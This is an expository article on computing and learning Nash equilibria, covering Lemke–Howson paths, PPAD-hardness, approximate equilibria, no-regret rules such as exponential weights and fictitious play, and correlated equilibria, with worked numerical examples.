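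Without ties, each turning point on the path has only one way forward and one way back. The path therefore cannot fork or run into itself, and since there are finitely many turning points, it must end at an equilibrium. This is a second proof that two-player games have equilibria, and unlike Nash's, it gives a procedure for finding one. In some games, however, the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of options. Each run also finds only one equilibrium, though *Strategies for quantum-enabled Bitcoin miners* (2026) notes that starting in a different direction can lead to others.

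### Ties

A two-player game is degenerate if some strategy has more pure best responses than pure strategies in its support. Payoffs drawn at random from a continuous range almost never produce such a game. But ties are common when payoffs can only be 0 or 1, or when different plans in a game with several moves lead to the same result.

Suppose the row player in the two-player example gets a third row that pays c in either column, and the column player loses c. The equilibria depend on whether c is below, equal to or above the original game's value of 0.75.

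| Fixed payment c | Row player's equilibrium strategies | Probability of column 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | Rows 1 and 2 with probabilities 1/4 and 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 0.75 | That mixture, row 3, or any mixture of the two | 1/4 |
| 0.76 | Row 3 only | Anything from 0.24 to about 0.253 |

When row 3's payoff is 0.74 in both columns, the mixture of rows 1 and 2 dominates it. At 0.75, the row player's equilibrium strategies form a line segment. At 0.76, the column player can choose any mixture within a range, because both columns lose the same amount against row 3. Raising row 3's payoff by 0.02 therefore moves the row player from never using row 3 to always using it, although the value of the game rises by only 0.01.

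In one of Nash's examples, each player's payoff depends only on what the other does, so neither can gain by switching and every combination of strategies is an equilibrium. In another, both players receive 1 if they both choose their first option and 0 otherwise. Both choosing the first option is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing the second, since neither player gains by switching alone. But in the second equilibrium, a player who saw even a slight chance of the other choosing the first option would prefer to switch, and Nash called this equilibrium an example of instability.

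In zero-sum games, having many equilibria is harmless. Nash proved that each player's equilibrium strategies form a convex polytope, and that any equilibrium strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other. The second property fails in the three-player example, where it is an equilibrium for everyone to play A or for everyone to play B, but not for some to play A and others B.

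Ties can make the Lemke–Howson path fork, because two options may become best responses at once. The usual remedy is to change the payoffs by tiny amounts that break all ties consistently. In software, rounding errors may make options that should tie differ in the last decimal place. A program can avoid testing payoffs for exact equality by checking whether the largest possible gain is below a small tolerance.

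### Three or more players

With more than two players, the equal-payoff equations are no longer linear even when the supports are known. In the three-player example, let x, y and z again be the probabilities of choosing A. If all three players mix, the equations are

4yz = 1, 4xz = 1 and 4xy = 1.

The equations have two solutions, with x, y and z all equal to 1/2 or all equal to −1/2, and only the first consists of probabilities. Each player then has an expected payoff of 1, the same as from choosing B for certain. Other supports add only the two pure equilibria. For instance, if player 1 chooses A for certain and the others mix, their equations give y = z = 1/4. This is not an equilibrium, because A gives player 1 an expected payoff of only 4/16 = 1/4, and player 1 would gain 3/4 by switching to B.

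If the payoff of 4 becomes 2, the equations for the mixed equilibrium are 2yz = 1, 2xz = 1 and 2xy = 1, so each player chooses A with probability 1/√2, or about 0.707. This probability is irrational, although every payoff is a whole number. In a two-player game with whole-number payoffs, the probabilities at an isolated equilibrium are always rational, because they are the unique solution of linear equations with rational coefficients. With three or more players, a program that stores probabilities as fractions may only be able to approximate the equilibrium.

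The modified game also has two pure equilibria, so a program could avoid the irrational one. Nash's 1951 paper gives a simplified poker game whose only equilibrium is irrational. Three players each receive one card, either high or low, and act in turn. Once a player opens the betting, the others can call, and the highest hands that have bet share the pot. Nash used dominance and arguments by contradiction to eliminate all but four of the unknown probabilities. The remaining equations have a single solution in the permitted range.

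In that solution, the first player opens with a high card with probability (21 − √321)/10, or about 0.308, and never opens with a low one. The second player opens with a high card about 83% of the time and with a low card about 4% of the time. If the first two players pass, the third bluffs with a low card about 64% of the time. On average, the first two players lose and the third wins.

The number of possible solutions grows quickly with the number of options. Irem Portakal's *Polynomial systems arising from Nash equilibria* works through a game with three players and three options each. If every player uses all three options, the equations have at most ten isolated solutions. For one set of payoffs, Portakal's software found all ten. Eight involved complex numbers and one included negative probabilities, which left a single equilibrium, with probabilities (1/7, 2/7, 4/7), (3/8, 3/8, 1/4)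 and (5/9, 1/9, 1/3). Finding every equilibrium of such a game would require considering all 7³ = 343 combinations of supports.

Anyone who needs only one equilibrium can use a numerical search. Fischer and Gupte extended their program to any number of players and found that their solver often reached an equilibrium quickly but then spent a long time checking that no better solution existed. Since the sum of the gains cannot be negative, they replaced the maximisation with a search for any point where that sum is zero. They compared this search with three methods from the Gambit package. One of these, the quantal response method, starts with players who choose at random and follows the equilibria as the players become more responsive to payoffs. The table gives average times in seconds for ten random games of each size on a laptop, with each failure counted as 900 seconds, the time limit.

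| Players and options | Fischer and Gupte's search | Quantal response | Global Newton | Simplicial subdivision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 players, 10 options | 0.33 | 0.36 | 91 | 383 |
| 5 players, 5 options | 2.2 | 2.1 | 541 | 633 |
| 5 players, 10 options | 209 | 564 | 900 | 900 |

Fischer and Gupte conclude that their search is faster than the alternatives. The results support this for the largest games, but the quantal response method did as well or slightly better on some of the smaller ones. With five players, doubling each player's options from five to ten multiplied the number of outcomes by 32 and made their search almost a hundred times slower.

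### How hard the problem is

Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, even with two players. Li and Li credit this result to Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou and to Chen, Deng and Teng. PPAD is the class of search problems that can be translated into following a path like Lemke and Howson's. Such a path is like a route through a network of one-way streets in which each junction has at most one street in and one street out. A driver who starts at a junction with a street out but none in must eventually reach a dead end. Finding the dead end is hard because the network can be exponentially large, and it is described only by a short program that gives each junction's neighbours.

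PPAD-completeness means that a polynomial-time algorithm for solving every two-player game would give one for every other problem in PPAD. Most computer scientists think that no such algorithm exists, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, every method for finding an equilibrium must be slow on some games. This includes easily computed learning rules, since Conitzer and Sandholm point out that players who reach an equilibrium by following such rules are also carrying out an algorithm.

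The result does not show that any particular game is hard. Fast algorithms exist for zero-sum games and for random games with payoffs of 0 and 1. But *The Complexity of Sparse Win-Lose Bimatrix Games* (2026) proved that the problem remains PPAD-hard for two-player games in which all payoffs are 0 or 1 and each row and column contains at most three 1s. This holds even for approximate equilibria, where each player could still gain a small amount by changing strategy, and the allowed gain shrinks as an inverse power of the size of the game.

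Questions about particular kinds of equilibria are harder still. Conitzer and Sandholm turn a logical formula with n variables into a symmetric two-player game. Each way of making the formula true corresponds to an equilibrium that gives each player a payoff of n − 1. The game always has one other equilibrium, where both players choose a fallback option and receive a small payoff. Deciding whether the game has an equilibrium with higher payoffs than the fallback is therefore as hard as deciding whether the formula can be true, a standard NP-complete problem. The same construction shows that deciding whether any equilibrium uses a given option is NP-hard. Counting a game's equilibria is at least as hard as counting the ways to make a formula true.

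### Settling for a small gain

An ε-approximate equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain more than ε, the error, by switching. To compare games, researchers scale all payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, so every combination has an error of at most 1. The payoffs in the two-player example span a range of 3, so the even mix, from which a player can gain up to 0.5 by switching, has a scaled error of 1/6. A combination with a small error can still be far from any exact equilibrium. For example, if row 1's payoff is always 0.01 higher than row 2's, a player who chooses row 2 loses only 0.01, although every equilibrium uses row 1 alone.

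A simple method guarantees an error of at most 1/2 in any two-player game whose payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It starts from any row, finds the column player's best response to it, and then finds the row player's best response to that column. The row player mixes the two rows equally, and the column player plays the column. The row player is best responding half the time, so they can gain at most 1/2. The column player is best responding to the first row and can gain at most 1 against the second, so their average gain is also at most 1/2. In the two-player example, starting from row 1 leads to column 2 and then to row 2. The column player has nothing to gain against the even mix of rows, and the row player can gain 0.5, which is an error of 1/6 after scaling.

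More elaborate polynomial-time methods reduced the guaranteed error to about 0.339 and, after fifteen years without progress, to just above 1/3. In October 2026, Li and Li lowered it to about 0.3095, using OpenAI's coding tool Codex to propose the algorithm and develop the proof. Their method first adjusts both players' strategies to reduce the larger of the two gains until no small change helps, then builds a better pair of strategies from the result. The first step can get stuck because each player's gain is convex in the opponent's strategy when the player's own is held fixed, but need not be convex in both together.

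Smaller errors are possible with more time. An exact equilibrium can be approximated by drawing a sample of options from each player's strategy and replacing the strategies with the observed frequencies. If each player has N options, a sample size proportional to (log N)/ε² is enough for some sample to give an ε-approximate equilibrium. A program can find one without knowing the exact equilibrium by trying all possible samples of that size. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta used this argument to obtain an algorithm whose running time is N raised to a power proportional to (log N)/ε². The method is mainly of theoretical interest, because (log N)/ε² is already about 690 with 1,000 options and an error of 0.1.

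A much faster algorithm is unlikely. Golowich (2026), in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, proved that if two conjectures about PPAD hold, no algorithm can substantially reduce the exponent for errors that shrink slowly as the game grows. The first conjecture, PCP for PPAD, is that a certain problem about circuits remains PPAD-hard even if a solution may violate a small fixed fraction of the constraints (*Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models*, 2026). OpenAI announced a proof of it in 2026. The second, PPAD-ETH, is that the path-following problem takes nearly exponential time, and it remains open.

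With three players, polynomial-time algorithms can guarantee an error of about 1/2, but the known guarantees approach 1 as the number of players grows. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that if PPAD-ETH holds, then for any fixed error below 1, even 0.99, there is a number of players for which no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee that error.

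Their proof turns a hard two-player game into a game with many players. Each player submits a list of proposed plays for the original game, and a filter repeatedly reduces the weight of lists with low-scoring proposals. A player receives 1 if the filter never reduces the weight of their list, and 0 otherwise. The filter is strict enough to keep the average payoff close to 0. But unless the proposals reveal an approximate equilibrium of the original game, any player could get almost 1 by switching to a better list. Even a very rough equilibrium of the many-player game must therefore reveal a good approximate equilibrium of the original game.

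Deng and colleagues measure running time against the full payoff table, so the difficulty does not come from the table's size. In 2026, preprints by OpenAI and by Anthropic's model Claude reported faster algorithms that would refute the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about logical formulas that is similar to PPAD-ETH. Deng and colleagues point out that PPAD-ETH already allows for speedups of the reported size, so these results do not directly contradict it.

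## Running learning rules on the simplex

Computing an equilibrium can be hard, but players in a repeated game can also adjust their strategies after each round based on the payoffs they have seen. A learning rule is a formula for a player's next strategy. The standard rules take only a few lines of arithmetic because a player's expected payoff is linear in their own probabilities.

Let x_t be one player's mixed strategy in round t, and v_t that player's payoff vector in the same round. The vector is the gradient of the expected payoff at every point of the simplex, so it gives the payoff of every strategy the player could have used in that round. The player can also add up the vectors from different rounds. A fixed strategy x would have earned

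⟨x, v_1⟩ + … + ⟨x, v_t⟩ = ⟨x, s_t⟩, where s_t = v_1 + … + v_t.

A player with m options therefore needs only the m running totals in s_t to compare all fixed strategies, no matter how long the game has lasted. If payoffs were nonlinear in x, the player would have to store a separate payoff function for every round.

Regret is how much more the best fixed strategy would have earned over the past rounds than the player did earn. After T rounds it is

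R_T = max_k s_T(k) − Σ_t ⟨x_t, v_t⟩.

The maximum needs to cover only pure strategies because, as with best responses, no mixture can do better than the best pure strategy. Suppose the row player in the two-player example mixes evenly for three rounds while the column player chooses column 1, then column 2 twice. The payoff vectors are (3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1), which sum to (3, 2). The row player's expected payoffs total 2.5, while always playing row 1 would have earned 3, so the regret is 0.5. A rule has no regret if R_T/T tends to zero or below as T grows, whatever the opponents do.

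### Four rules

In the table below, η is a positive number that sets the size of each step.

| Rule | Next strategy | What the player must know |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play | A best response to the frequencies of the opponent's past choices | Own payoff table and the opponent's past choices |
| Projected gradient | The point of the simplex nearest to x_t + ηv_t | The payoff vector v_t |
| Exponential weights | x_t(k) · exp(ηv_t(k)), rescaled to sum to 1 | The payoff vector v_t |
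| Replicator equation | Each x(k) changes at the rate x(k) · (v(k) − ⟨x, v⟩) | The payoff vector at every moment |

None of the rules requires knowing the opponents' payoffs. A player who knows their own payoff table can find v_t from the opponent's choice. For example, when the column player chooses column 1, the row player's payoff vector is (3, 0).

According to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), George Brown proposed fictitious play in 1949 as a computer algorithm for solving two-player zero-sum games. In a two-player game, an option's expected payoff against the opponent's past frequencies is the total it would have earned so far divided by the number of rounds, so the player chooses the option with the largest total. With several opponents, the option with the highest expected payoff against their separate frequencies may not have the largest total, because those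 frequencies leave out correlation between the opponents' choices.

Suppose both players in the two-player example mix evenly, so the row player's payoff vector is (1.5, 0.5). Under projected gradient with a step size of 0.1, the row player adds (0.15, 0.05) to (0.5, 0.5) and gets (0.65, 0.55). These numbers sum to 1.2, and subtracting 0.1 from each gives the nearest point of the simplex, (0.55, 0.45). If an entry would become negative, the player sets it to zero and subtracts the excess equally from the others. For example, the nearest point to (0.9, 0.4, −0.1) is (0.75, 0.25, 0).

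Exponential weights multiplies the probabilities instead of adding to them. With a rate of 0.5, the factors for the two rows are e^0.75, or about 2.12, and e^0.25, or about 1.28. After rescaling, the row mix is about (0.62, 0.38). The column player's payoff vector is (−1.5, −0.5), so the same rule gives a column mix of about (0.38, 0.62). Row 1 and column 1 each have an equilibrium probability of 1/4, so the column player has moved towards equilibrium and the row player has moved away from it.

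The two rates are on different scales. With a rate of 0.2, exponential weights would also have moved the row player to about (0.55, 0.45). But the rules differ near a corner. If the row player starts from (0.01, 0.99) with the same payoff vector, projected gradient with step size 0.1 leads to (0.06, 0.94), while exponential weights with rate 0.2 leads to about (0.012, 0.988). Exponential weights changes small probabilities slowly and, unlike projected gradient, never reduces them to zero.

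The replicator equation comes from evolutionary game theory, where x(k) is the share of a population that uses option k. The share grows if the option's payoff is above the population's average payoff. At the even mix, row 1's share grows at a rate of 0.5 × (1.5 − 1) = 0.25.

This equation is the limit of exponential weights as the steps become small and frequent. Taking logarithms in the rule for exponential weights gives

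ln x_{t+1}(k) − ln x_t(k) = ηv_t(k) − ln Σ_l x_t(l) · exp(ηv_t(l)).

For small η, the last term is η⟨x_t, v_t⟩ plus an error of order η². If each round takes η units of time, dividing by η and letting η shrink to zero leaves v(k) − ⟨x, v⟩ as the rate of change of ln x(k). Multiplying by x(k) gives the replicator equation. At the even mix, one round with η = 0.01 moves row 1's probability from 0.5 to about 0.5025, which matches the replicator equation's rate of 0.25 per unit of time.

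### Following the leader, with a penalty

Fictitious play does badly against an opponent who understands it. In the two-player example, a column player who knows that the row player always chooses the row with the larger running total can always choose the column where that row pays nothing. The row player then earns nothing. Each of these choices raises the lower running total, so the two totals stay close together. After 1,000 rounds, the column player has chosen column 1 about 250 times and column 2 about 750 times, and the row player would have earned about 750 by keeping to either row. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) gives a short proof that extends this to every deterministic rule, since an opponent can always give the predicted option a payoff of 0 and the others a payoff of 1.

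The row player can avoid the problem by mixing when the running totals are close. Follow the regularized leader does this by subtracting a penalty h(x), which is smallest at the uniform mix:

x_{t+1} = the x in the simplex that maximises ⟨x, s_t⟩ − h(x)/η.

The penalty ensures that the strategy changes only slightly when the running totals change slightly. Without it, the maximum is at a corner, and the rule becomes fictitious play in a two-player game. Boone and Mertikopoulos (2023), in *The Equivalence of Dynamic and Strategic Stability under Regularized Learning in Games*, derive projected gradient and exponential weights from this rule by choosing different penalties.

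If h(x) is half the sum of the squared probabilities, completing the square shows that the maximiser is the point of the simplex nearest to ηs_t. From a uniform start, this is the same as projected gradient as long as no probability reaches zero, but the two can differ at the boundary. Suppose row 1 has led for so long that both versions put probability 1 on it, and row 2 then begins to do better. Projected gradient shifts probability to row 2 at once, while the version based on running totals keeps all the probability on row 1 until that row's lead has shrunk enough.

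If h(x) = Σ_k x(k) ln x(k), the maximum occurs where ηs_t(k) − ln x(k) is the same for every option, so x(k) is proportional to exp(ηs_t(k)). This is exponential weights from a uniform start. With s_1 = (1.5, 0.5) and η = 0.5, the quantity to maximise is 1.5 for row 1 alone and about 2.386 for the even mix. Its maximum is about 2.448, at the mix (0.62, 0.38) found above.

### Bounding the regret

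Exponential weights has a short regret bound. Assume that all payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and that the player starts from the uniform mix. Let W_t = Σ_k exp(ηs_t(k)), so that W_0 = m. In round t the player gives option k the probability exp(ηs_{t−1}(k))/W_{t−1}, and therefore

W_t / W_{t−1} = Σ_k x_t(k) · exp(ηv_t(k)).

The right-hand side is the average of exp(ηv_t(k)) when the player draws k from x_t. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for quantities between 0 and 1, says that the logarithm of this average is at most η times the average of v_t(k), plus η²/8. The proof uses linearity here, because the average of v_t(k) has to be the player's payoff, ⟨x_t, v_t⟩. Adding up the logarithms over T rounds gives

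ln W_T ≤ ln m + η Σ_t ⟨x_t, v_t⟩ + η²T/8.

W_T is also at least as large as each of its terms, so ln W_T ≥ η max_k s_T(k). Combining the two inequalities and dividing by η gives

max_k s_T(k) − Σ_t ⟨x_t, v_t⟩ ≤ (ln m)/η + ηT/8.

By linearity again, the left-hand side is the regret against every fixed mixed strategy as well as every pure one. The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln m / T), which gives

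R_T ≤ √(T ln m / 2).

The proof makes no assumption about how the opponents choose, so the bound holds even if they know x_t in advance. In the two-player example, payoffs range from 0 to 3, so the regret bound is three times as large, or about 56 over 1,000 rounds. For any sequence of 1,000 columns, some row earns at least 750 in total. Exponential weights therefore guarantees an expected total of at least 694, even against the opponent who kept fictitious play's payoff at zero.

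Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret Learning and Mixed Nash Equilibria*, note that regret growing in proportion to √T over T rounds is the best possible in the worst case. For 1,000 rounds with payoffs between 0 and 1, going from 2 options to 1,000 only raises the exponential weights bound from 18.6 to 58.8. A similar proof for projected gradient, which tracks the squared distance to the best option, gives a bound of √(T(m − 1))/2 for m options. That is slightly better with 2 options, at 15.8, but far worse with 1,000, at about 500.

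In continuous time, the regret has a bound that does not grow with T. Ying (2024), in *A note on continuous-time online learning*, proves this with the function G(s) = (1/η) ln Σ_k exp(ηs(k)), whose gradient is the exponential-weights strategy x. As the running totals s change at the rate v, G changes at the rate ⟨x, v⟩, which is the player's payoff. The total payoff is therefore G at the end minus G at the start. Since G starts at (ln m)/η and ends no lower than the largest running total, the regret is at most (ln m)/η.

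For other penalties, the corresponding bound is the difference between the largest and smallest values of h, divided by η. *The Impact of Uncertainty on Regularized Learning in Games* (Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos, 2025) credits this result to *A continuous-time approach to online optimization* (Kwon and Mertikopoulos, 2014), which splits the regret of discrete rules into a continuous-time part and a part due to moving in steps. In the bound for exponential weights, the second part is ηT/8, which arises because a player who acts in rounds always responds to payoffs that may already have changed. Without that delay, a larger η is always better, and Ying concludes that following the leader is optimal in continuous time.

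### Choosing the step size

A player who acts in rounds learns slowly if η is small and overreacts to recent payoffs if it is large. With two options, 1,000 rounds and payoffs between 0 and 1, the rate that minimizes the bound is about 0.074. A rate ten times larger or smaller raises the bound from 18.6 to about 94. The best rate also depends on the units of the payoffs. In the two-player example it is a third as large, about 0.025, and a player who switches from dollars to cents should divide it by 100.

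The formula for the best rate requires knowing the number of rounds, T. If T is unknown, the player can use the doubling trick, guessing a length and restarting with a guess twice as long whenever play outlasts it. Alternatively, the player can let η shrink in proportion to 1/√t. Kwon and Mertikopoulos prove that rules designed for an unknown number of rounds can keep regret of order √T without restarts.

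All of this assumes that the player sees the whole payoff vector, but someone choosing between routes to work may learn only how long the chosen route took. This is called bandit feedback, after "one-armed bandit", a nickname for the slot machine. The player can still estimate the vector by dividing the chosen option's payoff by the probability of playing it and entering zero for every other option.

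Suppose a row player with mix (0.2, 0.8) has the payoff vector (1.5, 0.5). With probability 0.2 the player chooses row 1 and records (1.5/0.2, 0) = (7.5, 0), and with probability 0.8 the player chooses row 2 and records (0, 0.5/0.8) = (0, 0.625). These estimates average to the true vector (1.5, 0.5). The estimated payoff of each fixed strategy is therefore also correct on average, because it is linear in the payoff vector. But individual estimates can be very large when a row has a small probability, so many versions of the method add a little uniform exploration.

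Exponential weights with these estimates is known as Exp3. Ying bounds its expected regret by √(2Tm ln m) when payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and are set in advance. This is 2√m times the bound with full information. For two options and 1,000 rounds, the bound is about 53 instead of 18.6. With 1,000 options, the factor is 63. Seeing only one payoff per round is therefore a minor handicap in small games but becomes serious as the number of options grows.

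### Time averages in zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, low regret for both players brings their average strategies close to equilibrium. Let A be the row player's payoff matrix, x_t and y_t the strategies of the row and column players, and x̄ and ȳ their averages over T rounds. The payoff vectors Ay_t add up to T·Aȳ, because with a single opponent they are linear in the opponent's strategy. When we add the two players' regrets, the payoffs they actually received cancel, which leaves

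(R_row + R_column)/T = max_k (Aȳ)(k) − min_j (x̄ᵀA)(j).

The right-hand side is the gap between the bounds on the value, which equals the sum of what each player could gain by deviating alone from (x̄, ȳ). If both players in the two-player example use exponential weights for 1,000 rounds, the gap is at most about 0.11. Reducing this bound to 0.011 takes 100,000 rounds. The argument doesn't use the minimax theorem, so it also serves as a proof of that theorem. The result applies only to the average strategies, and the strategies played in each round may keep circling the equilibrium.

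Fictitious play has no comparable regret guarantee, but its averages still approach equilibrium when both players in a zero-sum game use it. Brown conjectured this, and Robinson (1951) proved it in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*. Her theorem covers both players who update at the same time and players who take turns, and she noted that taking turns seemed to converge faster in numerical examples. Berger points out in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* that Brown's own process updated beliefs in a different order from the one in modern textbooks.

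Robinson's proof is by induction on the size of the payoff table. It shows that the total gap, which is the gap between the bounds times the number of rounds t, eventually stays below εt for any ε > 0, so the gap itself tends to zero. She divides play into long blocks. If some row or column is never a best response during a block, the players are in effect playing a smaller game, for which the result already holds, so the total gap grows slowly. If every row and column is a best response at some time during the block, the running totals cannot have drifted far apart, so the total gap is small compared with t.

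In the two-player example, suppose both players start with their first option and choose it whenever there is a tie. After 41 rounds, the row player has used row 1 49% of the time. That share then falls and rises again, with later peaks of 37% after 117 rounds and 30% after 517. Between rounds 41 and 517, the lower bound on the game's value goes from 0.512 to 0.696, and the upper bound from 0.756 to 0.750.

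The gap in this example shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√t, the rate that Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 for all zero-sum games. Robinson's proof guarantees only t^(−1/(m+n−2)) for a table with m rows and n columns. If each player has ten options, reducing that bound tenfold takes 10^18 times as many rounds. Constantinos Daskalakis and Qinxuan Pan found a counterexample to Karlin's conjecture in 2014, but it relied on breaking ties in the least favourable way. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives a counterexample that does not rely on how ties are broken. Each player has ten options, no ties occur after the first round, and the gap shrinks no faster than t^(−1/3).

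Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then proved that no power of t works for every game. For each whole number k ≥ 2, they construct a game with (k + 1)² − 5 options per player in which the gap shrinks as t^(−1/k). They developed the construction with the help of ChatGPT and Gemini and checked it in the proof language Lean. With k = 4, reducing the gap tenfold takes 10,000 times as many rounds. These games are extreme, however, and the one with k = 4 takes about 10^67 rounds to complete the first phase of its pattern. Karlin's rate does hold for tables like the two-player example's, with positive payoffs on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, if the players break ties in a fixed order.

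Much of the slowness comes from moving in discrete steps. Christopher Harris showed in 1998 that the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/t in continuous time, as *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) recounts.

### Correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium

Outside zero-sum games, average strategies need not approach a Nash equilibrium. In 1964, Lloyd Shapley found a variation on rock-paper-scissors in which fictitious play never approaches one. Low regret restricts the joint distribution of play instead. We can sample from this distribution by picking a past round at random and letting the players use their strategies from that round. The players' choices can be correlated in this distribution even though they randomise independently within each round.

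A coarse correlated equilibrium is a joint distribution of outcomes in which no player could do better on average by committing in advance to one fixed option. Over T rounds, the most a player could have gained per round from such a commitment is R_T/T. If this is at most ε for every player, the joint distribution of outcomes over those rounds is a coarse correlated equilibrium with an error of at most ε (*Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization*, 2025). The result holds for any number of players because it uses the joint distribution itself rather than the product of the players' separate averages.

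Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium, from 1974, is more demanding. A mediator draws an outcome from the joint distribution and privately tells each player which option to use, and no player can gain by disobeying after hearing the recommendation. In the game of chicken, for example, the mediator can be a traffic light. A driver who sees green knows that the other will stop, and gets 5 by going or 4 by stopping. A driver who sees red gets 1 by stopping or 0 by going.

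In rock-paper-scissors, a coarse correlated equilibrium need not be a correlated equilibrium. Suppose a mediator always recommends the same hand to both players, choosing each hand a third of the time. The players always tie, and a player who committed to any one hand instead would also break even on average, so this scheme is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But a player who hears "rock" knows that the opponent will show rock too and would rather show paper, so the scheme is not a correlated equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players' choices are independent.

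Players can reach correlated equilibria by keeping swap regret low, which is a stronger measure than ordinary regret. Swap regret is the most a player could have gained by replacing every use of each option with some other option. Hartline describes a method by Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour that runs one copy of a no-regret rule for each option. Each copy recommends a mix, and the player finds a mix that stays the same when they use it to draw a copy and then draw an option from that copy's recommendation. If the first copy recommends (0.8, 0.2) and the second (0.4, 0.6), that mix is (2/3, 1/3). Each copy then learns from the share of play assigned to it, and the total swap regret is at most the sum of the copies' regrets.

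Both kinds of correlated equilibrium are also easier to compute than Nash equilibria. Their conditions are linear in the probabilities of the outcomes, so a linear program can find one from the full payoff table in polynomial time. A Nash equilibrium requires the joint distribution to also be a product of the players' own distributions, and this constraint is not linear.

This convenience comes with weaker predictions. In the three-player example, suppose all three players choose A together with probability p and B together otherwise. Each receives 1 + 3p on average, while always choosing A would yield 4p and always choosing B would yield 1. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium for every p, so average payoffs could be anything from 1 to 4. Low regret rules out an average well below 1, because each player could have secured 1 by always choosing B.

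A coarse correlated equilibrium can even consist entirely of strictly dominated strategies. Boone and Mertikopoulos adapt an example by Yannick Viossat and Andriy Zapechelnyuk in which both players have the following payoff table, with a player's own choices as rows and the other player's as columns.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
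| D | −1/3 | −1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

A's payoff is always 1/3 higher than B's, and C's is always 1/3 higher than D's. If the players alternate between both choosing B and both choosing D, each receives 2/3 every round. Any fixed option would yield at most 1/2 on average, so their regret is negative. Their swap regret is positive, however, because each could gain 1/3 every round by switching from B to A and from D to C.

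Exponential weights would not produce this pattern in the long run. A's running total gains 1/3 on B's in every round, so the ratio of B's probability to A's is multiplied by exp(−η/3) each round. With a learning rate of η = 0.5, the ratio falls below 1% of its starting value within 30 rounds. The rule therefore does better here than its regret bound implies.

A player with low regret can still be manipulated. Hartline analyses a game in which a leader chooses Up or Down and a learner chooses Left, Middle or Right. In this version, each cell lists the learner's payoff first, then the leader's.

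| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.1, 0 | −1, −2 | 0, −2 |
| Down | −1, 0 | 1, −2 | 0, 2 |

If the leader used the same mixture in every round and the learner best responded to it, the leader could not average more than 0. Suppose instead that the leader plays Up for 500 rounds and then Down for 500, and that the learner always plays the action with the largest total payoff so far. The learner plays Left until about 50 rounds after the change, when Left's total has fallen from 50 to 0, and then switches to Right. Middle would now give the learner 1 per round, but its total is still about −450 and does not catch up with Right's until the end. The leader's total payoff over the 1,000 rounds is about 900.

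The learner earns about 0 in total, which is as much as the best fixed option would have earned, so it has almost no regret. Exponential weights can be manipulated in the same way because it also relies on running totals for the whole game. A learner with low swap regret cannot be manipulated this way, because replacing Right with Middle would have gained about 450.

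## Why learning often fails to settle at a mixed equilibrium

Low regret limits how much more a player could have gained over all past rounds combined, but not how far the current strategies are from equilibrium. Near a mixed equilibrium, these strategies often circle or move away, even while their time averages converge. This happens because expected payoffs are linear, which also makes learning rules easy to write.

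### Why nothing pulls a player back

In the two-player example, let a = x − 1/4 and b = y − 1/4 be the players' deviations from their equilibrium probabilities. The row player's payoff vector is (3y, 1 − y), so row 1 leads row 2 by 4y − 1 = 4b. Projected gradient changes the probability of row 1 by half this lead times the step size. With very small steps, play therefore follows

da/dt = 2b

db/dt = −2a.

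The direction in which the row player moves depends only on the column player's deviation from equilibrium. Moving too far does not change the row player's payoff vector, so the row player keeps moving the same way until the column player responds. Play circles the equilibrium once every π units of time.

The same reasoning applies to any interior equilibrium. Let w list all the players' deviations. Close to the equilibrium, gradient play follows dw/dt = Mw, where the matrix M has one block for each pair of players. The block for players i and j describes how i's payoff vector responds to j's strategy. Since v_i does not depend on x_i, the diagonal blocks are zero, as Toonsi and Shamma show for games with pairwise payoffs. The trace of M, the sum of its diagonal entries, is therefore zero.

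The eigenvalues of M determine what happens to a small deviation from the equilibrium. Each eigenvalue λ contributes a term that changes as e^(λt). This term dies out if λ has a negative real part and grows if λ has a positive one, and an imaginary part makes it rotate. All small deviations die out exponentially only if every eigenvalue has a negative real part. But the eigenvalues add up to the trace, which is zero, so either some deviations grow or all the real parts are zero. In the two-player example the eigenvalues are ±2i, so play circles around the equilibrium.

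Now suppose the column player receives the same payoffs as the row player, which makes this a coordination game where both want to match. The mixed equilibrium is still at (1/4, 1/4), but db/dt = 2a and the eigenvalues are 2 and −2. The players' deviations grow if they are in the same direction and shrink if they are in opposite directions. If both players start at 0.26, projected gradient with a step size of 0.1 multiplies their deviations by 1.2 each step, and after 24 steps both choose their first option for certain. If both start at 0.24, both choose their second option for certain after 18 steps. In both cases, play moves away from the mixed equilibrium and settles at a strict one.

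The three-player example has a mixed equilibrium at which each player chooses A half the time. The eigenvalues there are 2, −1 and −1, which again add up to zero. Almost every starting point nearby leads to all three players choosing A or all three choosing B.

### Steps of finite size

With a step size of 0.1, projected gradient takes the two-player example from (a, b) to (a + 0.2b, b − 0.2a). Each step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √1.04, an increase of about 2%, because it follows a straight line that leaves the circle. Play that starts at x = 0.35 and y = 0.25 spirals outward, and at step 48 the row player stops using row 1. After that, play keeps looping, and each player drops their first option for part of every loop.

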